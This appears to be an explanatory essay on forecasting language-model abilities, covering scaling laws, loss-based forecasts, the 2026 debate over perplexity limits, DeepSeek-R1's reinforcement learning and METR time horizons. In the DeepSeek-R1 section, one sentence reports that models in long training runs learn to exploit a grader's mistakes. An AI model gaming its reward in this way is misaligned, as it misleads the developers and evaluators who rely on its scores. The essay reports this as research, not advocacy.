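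The second step also introduces error. The best small model, with a loss of 2.2, should score 25.03%, too close to guessing for a test of ordinary length to detect the difference. The small models' scores therefore contain almost no information about L₀, and the developer would have to estimate it from other models. If L₀ is really 1.98, curve A gives 48% and curve B 36%. The forecast should therefore range from 36% to 62%, even though the developer knows the loss to within about 1%.

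### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI made the best-known advance forecasts for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a power law fitted to smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The largest of those models used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and recorded its predictions before training ended. Here it skipped the loss and extrapolated the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

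−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

Taking the logarithm of the success rate makes early progress visible, such as a rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100. The method fails if a small model never solves the problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This was a real forecast over a long range, but it covered problems that small models could already solve sometimes, so it did not test whether one can foresee an ability that small models lack altogether.

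The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. A model must judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. For example, accepting a 90% chance of winning £100 against a 10% chance of losing £50 is a good decision even if the bet loses. Performance had fallen as models got larger, presumably because the larger models judged bets by their results, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

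Later work on open models found that forecasts were useful over a shorter range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tries to predict how often Pythia-12B, a model trained with 2.16 × 10²² operations, solves the problems in one benchmark. It withholds the checkpoints that used the most compute, fits a curve to the rest and compares the forecast with the known result. Forecasts were useful when the fitted checkpoints included some within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When all of them used less compute than that, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

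### Using public models and partial training runs

Training a series of small models is too expensive for most researchers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead used about 100 existing models. These models differ in their data and design, so equal compute doesn't give them equal ability. The researchers assume that a few numbers can summarise a model's abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those numbers. One family might need three times as much compute as another to reach the same numbers, but both should then get the same scores on a harder task.

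With this method, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that the researchers could predict from small models. They also report precisely predicting how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent, based on its results on simpler benchmarks. But GPT-4 was already a year old, and those results were known. To forecast the abilities of an untrained model, a developer must first predict its scores on the simpler benchmarks.

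In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to make such forecasts. Fine-tuning on examples of a task can bring out an ability in a model too small to show it from a prompt alone, and more examples bring it out in even smaller models. The team measured how the model size at which the ability appears changes with the number of examples, then estimated the size at which it would appear without fine-tuning. This makes a forecast possible even when the small models all score at chance when prompted. The method requires examples of the task, so it works only for abilities that someone has already thought of.

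Hu and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with a neural network, NeuNeu, that learns how scores develop during training. It predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, on 24 text collections.

Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The logistic curve's average error was 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true loss at every later step, which removed the first source of error. The logistic curve's error was about four times as high on models of unfamiliar size and design, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, as on new runs of familiar models.

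Averages over all the test runs for four of the benchmarks show where the improvement came from:

| Average error, in percentage points | Always guessing the task's average score | Logistic curve, true loss given | Neural network, earlier scores only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing passages) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
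| MMLU (broad exam) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Most of the gain came from the model's earlier scores. The token probabilities added a little more, and Hu and colleagues argue that averaging them into a single loss discards useful information. The errors also look small partly because the scores varied little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score gave an error of less than 4 points.

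NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were fairly good, with its 80% ranges containing the true score 77.6% of the time. But it needs the first fifth of the training run it is predicting. For a very large model, that much training is already extremely expensive, and an ability that appears late may not show in the scores by then.

### How many tasks improve predictably?

Lourie and colleagues reexamined an earlier set of experiments on 46 tasks, which the original researchers had used to argue that scores can be predicted from loss. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

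That share isn't a general rate for language models, because it depends on which tasks the makers included. Noisy tests may also explain some of the irregular results. In a second set of experiments, BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend over the models' narrow range of losses, but a trend was visible over the wider range in the first set.

The details of a test affected the trend. Ten tasks appeared in both sets, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set but improved steadily in the other, although both included models trained on the same web text. The experiments differed in things like model design, question wording and the number of answer options.

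The text used to measure the loss could even reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, the test of questions about a document. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on ordinary web text, but the C4 models did better when the same models and scores were compared at equal loss on computer code.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, nevertheless use loss to compare model designs. They cite a 2025 finding that models trained on the same text have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokenizer. Their own experiments supported this, using two kinds of Transformer, one that rescales its vectors before each part of a layer and one that rescales them afterwards, as in the 2017 original. On several tests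 easy enough for small models, both kinds followed the same curve of score against loss.

This is compatible with the figure of 39%. If two models trained on the same text both reach a loss of 2.0, they should do about equally well at arithmetic. But nobody knows how well until one of them exists, and the curve of arithmetic accuracy leading up to that loss may be flat, bent or noisy. Loss is therefore a good way to decide which of two designs is better on a given text, but a much weaker basis for predicting what the better one will be able to do. Developers also constantly change the training text, which makes even the comparison doubtful.

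*Small-Scale Experiments* gives reasons for caution about extrapolating even the loss. It fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves' predictions on models with up to 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, no reliable scaling law appeared. One was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model.

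Even well-tuned curves, when fitted to separate samples of 128 runs, agreed near the data but diverged further out and gave very different estimates of the floor. The choice between the two kinds of Transformer therefore depended on an assumption. The older design eventually overtakes the newer one if each has its own floor, but the newer one stays ahead if both have the same floor. The researchers preferred the newer design, partly because it was easier to tune.

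### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 these questions became part of a dispute about how to slow AI development. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, or equivalently loss, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He wants them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, called for such limits too, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

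Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Although he has the full internal record, he says he doesn't know what those will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

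Extrapolating loss over time can also go badly wrong. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, it would have fallen by less than 0.02 at the old rate, but it fell by almost 0.12. A scaling law can predict the loss of one training recipe as compute grows, but not when researchers will find a better recipe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the faster fall could be an artefact of measuring loss on a small sample of code, though he doubts it.

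Comparing different companies' models is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models both have a total penalty of 20 on the same sentence, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Dividing the total penalty by the number of words or characters, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 in 2019, solves this. The choice of test text is a harder problem to solve. A sample of OpenAI's code may favour models trained on similar code, and Lourie and colleagues' CoQA comparison shows that a different sample can reverse a ranking.

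A company could also raise its model's loss to make the model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity as one measure among several.

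Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using it as a limit, because loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

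OpenAI's own models support Kaplan's point. A Chinese commentary on his reply, by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives their losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. These results are consistent with the finding that equal loss means equal ability, because that finding covers only models pretrained on the same text, with no further training.

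Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would keep improving if their perplexity could not fall any further. He compared open-weight reasoning models using Epoch AI's index of general capability. Among models with the same perplexity before post-training, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on how low perplexity can go could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies that could no longer lower perplexity would put more work into other improvements.

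## Did abrupt gains continue after training went beyond predicting text?

OpenAI's o1 model, previewed in September 2024, had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but was far better at mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, while o1 averaged 74%. OpenAI had trained o1 further with reinforcement learning, and the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI published little about the method, but four months later *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained comparable models.

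### Training on problems with checkable answers

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts Transformer with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To turn it into a model called R1-Zero, the company used no worked solutions, only problems whose answers a program could check. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, with the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked sections.
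2. A program compared each answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. In mathematics, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. There was also a reward for keeping to the format.
3. The program compared each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

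The comparison in the third part gives each attempt a score called its advantage, A:

A = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no attempt scores better than another, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

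For the fourth part, let r be the probability of an attempt under the new parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training raises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − 0.001 × KL

where clip(r) holds r within fixed limits, so no attempt can pull the parameters too far in one update. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the current model every 400 steps, which allowed the model to change a great deal over the whole run.

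Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because in long training runs models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

### R1-Zero's scores during training

Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when checking its work. Reinforcement learning had included no examples of this, but the pretraining data probably contained many, since its web pages included a lot of mathematics and many answers written by OpenAI's models.

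DeepSeek caused one jump in the run, at step 8,200, by doubling the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both response length and scores rose sharply. Some attempts had presumably been running out of space before they reached an answer.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would like. The AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' replies to everyday requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. As with ChatGPT, much of the last stage went into making an existing ability easier to use. Worked examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-3 so much, consistently made R1 perform worse.

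### Why writing out steps helps

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before it outputs a token. Writing more tokens allows a longer sequence, because each one goes back into the first layer. If a 60-layer model writes 10,000 tokens, the longest chain of dependent calculations can run through about 600,000 layers.

In the earlier problem of tracking five cups, the cups start in the order A B C D E, and the instructions are to swap the first and third, then the second and third, then the first and fifth. A model that writes down the order after each swap produces C B A D E, then C A B D E, then E A B D C. Each line depends only on the line before it and one instruction, so a longer list of instructions requires more writing but not more layers.

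In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the problems a Transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it writes before answering. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the Transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the Transformer can track cups through a list of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a Transformer can work through a logic circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, which it probably can't do if it has to answer at once.

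These theorems apply to GPT-3's design as much as to o1's. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that pretraining will find them. People rarely write down every step of their thinking, so pretraining gives a model few complete examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards long calculations whenever they lead to more right answers, which is probably why R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer.

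### New abilities or more reliable ones?

This kind of training has to start with problems the model can already solve occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.16%, so the model will almost never get a reward to learn from. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning", and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out.

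*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given hundreds. By this measure, the training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of approaches the model would try.

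The original models can pass this test by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, so luck doesn't explain all of their correct answers.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from controlled experiments with artificial problems. Reinforcement learning extended what models could solve, even when they had 128 attempts at each problem. This happened only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within reach.

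The two possibilities are also less distinct than they sound. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will complete the solution in about 0.5% of attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the success rate rises to about 61%. The model could already do each step, but for a user who asks only once, solving the whole problem is effectively a new ability.

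### How big was the step?

Epoch AI has estimated that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Training compute for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was much larger, at 260-fold.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. R1 was much better than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model at mathematics but only a little better at software engineering, where checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning. Expressing the gain as training compute also leaves out the computing used to answer questions, which rises when a model writes thousands of tokens per question. Epoch AI notes that companies publish too little about how much computing they use in this later stage of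 training to establish a trend.

### Task lengths since 2023

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. One can write the underlying curve as

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

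where t is the human time, h the time horizon and k the steepness. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. This gives k ≈ 0.8, so GPT-5 should also have completed about a quarter of 8-hour tasks.

| Date | Model | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best at the time | about 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
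| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, new tasks | up to 27 hours |

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The apparent slowdown after February 2026 is not meaningful, because the last row of the table comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

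Progress has therefore become about twice as fast rather than jumped. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of 8 hours by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. He found that progress had sped up somewhat, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but without any very large jumps.

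A second series does have a jump at o1. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a set of unusual machine learning problems, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.9 hours in June 2024 and o1-preview at 6.2 hours in September. The error ranges don't overlap. Over the previous year, the horizon had doubled about every 5.3 months. At that rate the gain would have taken 9 months, so o1-preview was about half a year early. AI Impacts counts only leaps of more than 10 years, so it would not have counted this one. Over the next seven months, the record rose only to 8.4 hours, which put it roughly back on the long-run trend.

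The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is harder to judge. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 falls just outside it. METR had few tasks long enough to distinguish the two models. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, so Cotra has good reason to think the improvement was large.

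Equal multiples of human time may not mean equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At the old rate of doubling, the best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between about mid-2022 and mid-2024. The small difference in difficulty across that range could make progress in those years look faster than it was, but it can't explain the acceleration since 2025.

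The horizons of individual models are also less certain than the trend. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take humans 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

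### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, look more like a jump. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules by trial and error. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

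Scores from two dates eight months apart can't distinguish a jump from a fast, steady climb. If the best score was 1% in March and the odds of success (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) then rose by the same factor each month, the score would have been 16% in July, 46% in September and 79% in November. Only the results of models released in between could show whether any of them departed from that curve.

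Models' low starting scores on such tests are also partly by design, because test makers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. Scores depend on the program around the model too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one.

### An old method with a new signal

In several ways, reasoning models repeated the history of GPT-3. DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning to train a Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and OpenAI had used it with human ratings to make ChatGPT. For reasoning models, the training signal came instead from automatic checking, which let a model learn from its own attempts, much as next-token prediction had let earlier models learn from text that nobody had labelled.

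The method could work only once pretraining had produced language models that solved hard problems at least occasionally, so the later gains are partly a delayed result of pretraining.

Spending on reinforcement learning could also rise quickly because it started from a low base. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that share of the work 50-fold while raising its total training budget by only about half. A second 50-fold increase would require a far larger total budget. Spending on language models as a whole had similar room to grow until about 2020. Little is known about how fast companies have actually increased their spending on reinforcement learning.

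The acceleration of 2026 may have other causes. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall about seven times as fast that year. A METR report on Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives an estimate that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. According to the report, AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference.

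Checkable answers also cover a narrower range of tasks than web text does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from METR's chart with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has also begun to test judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.
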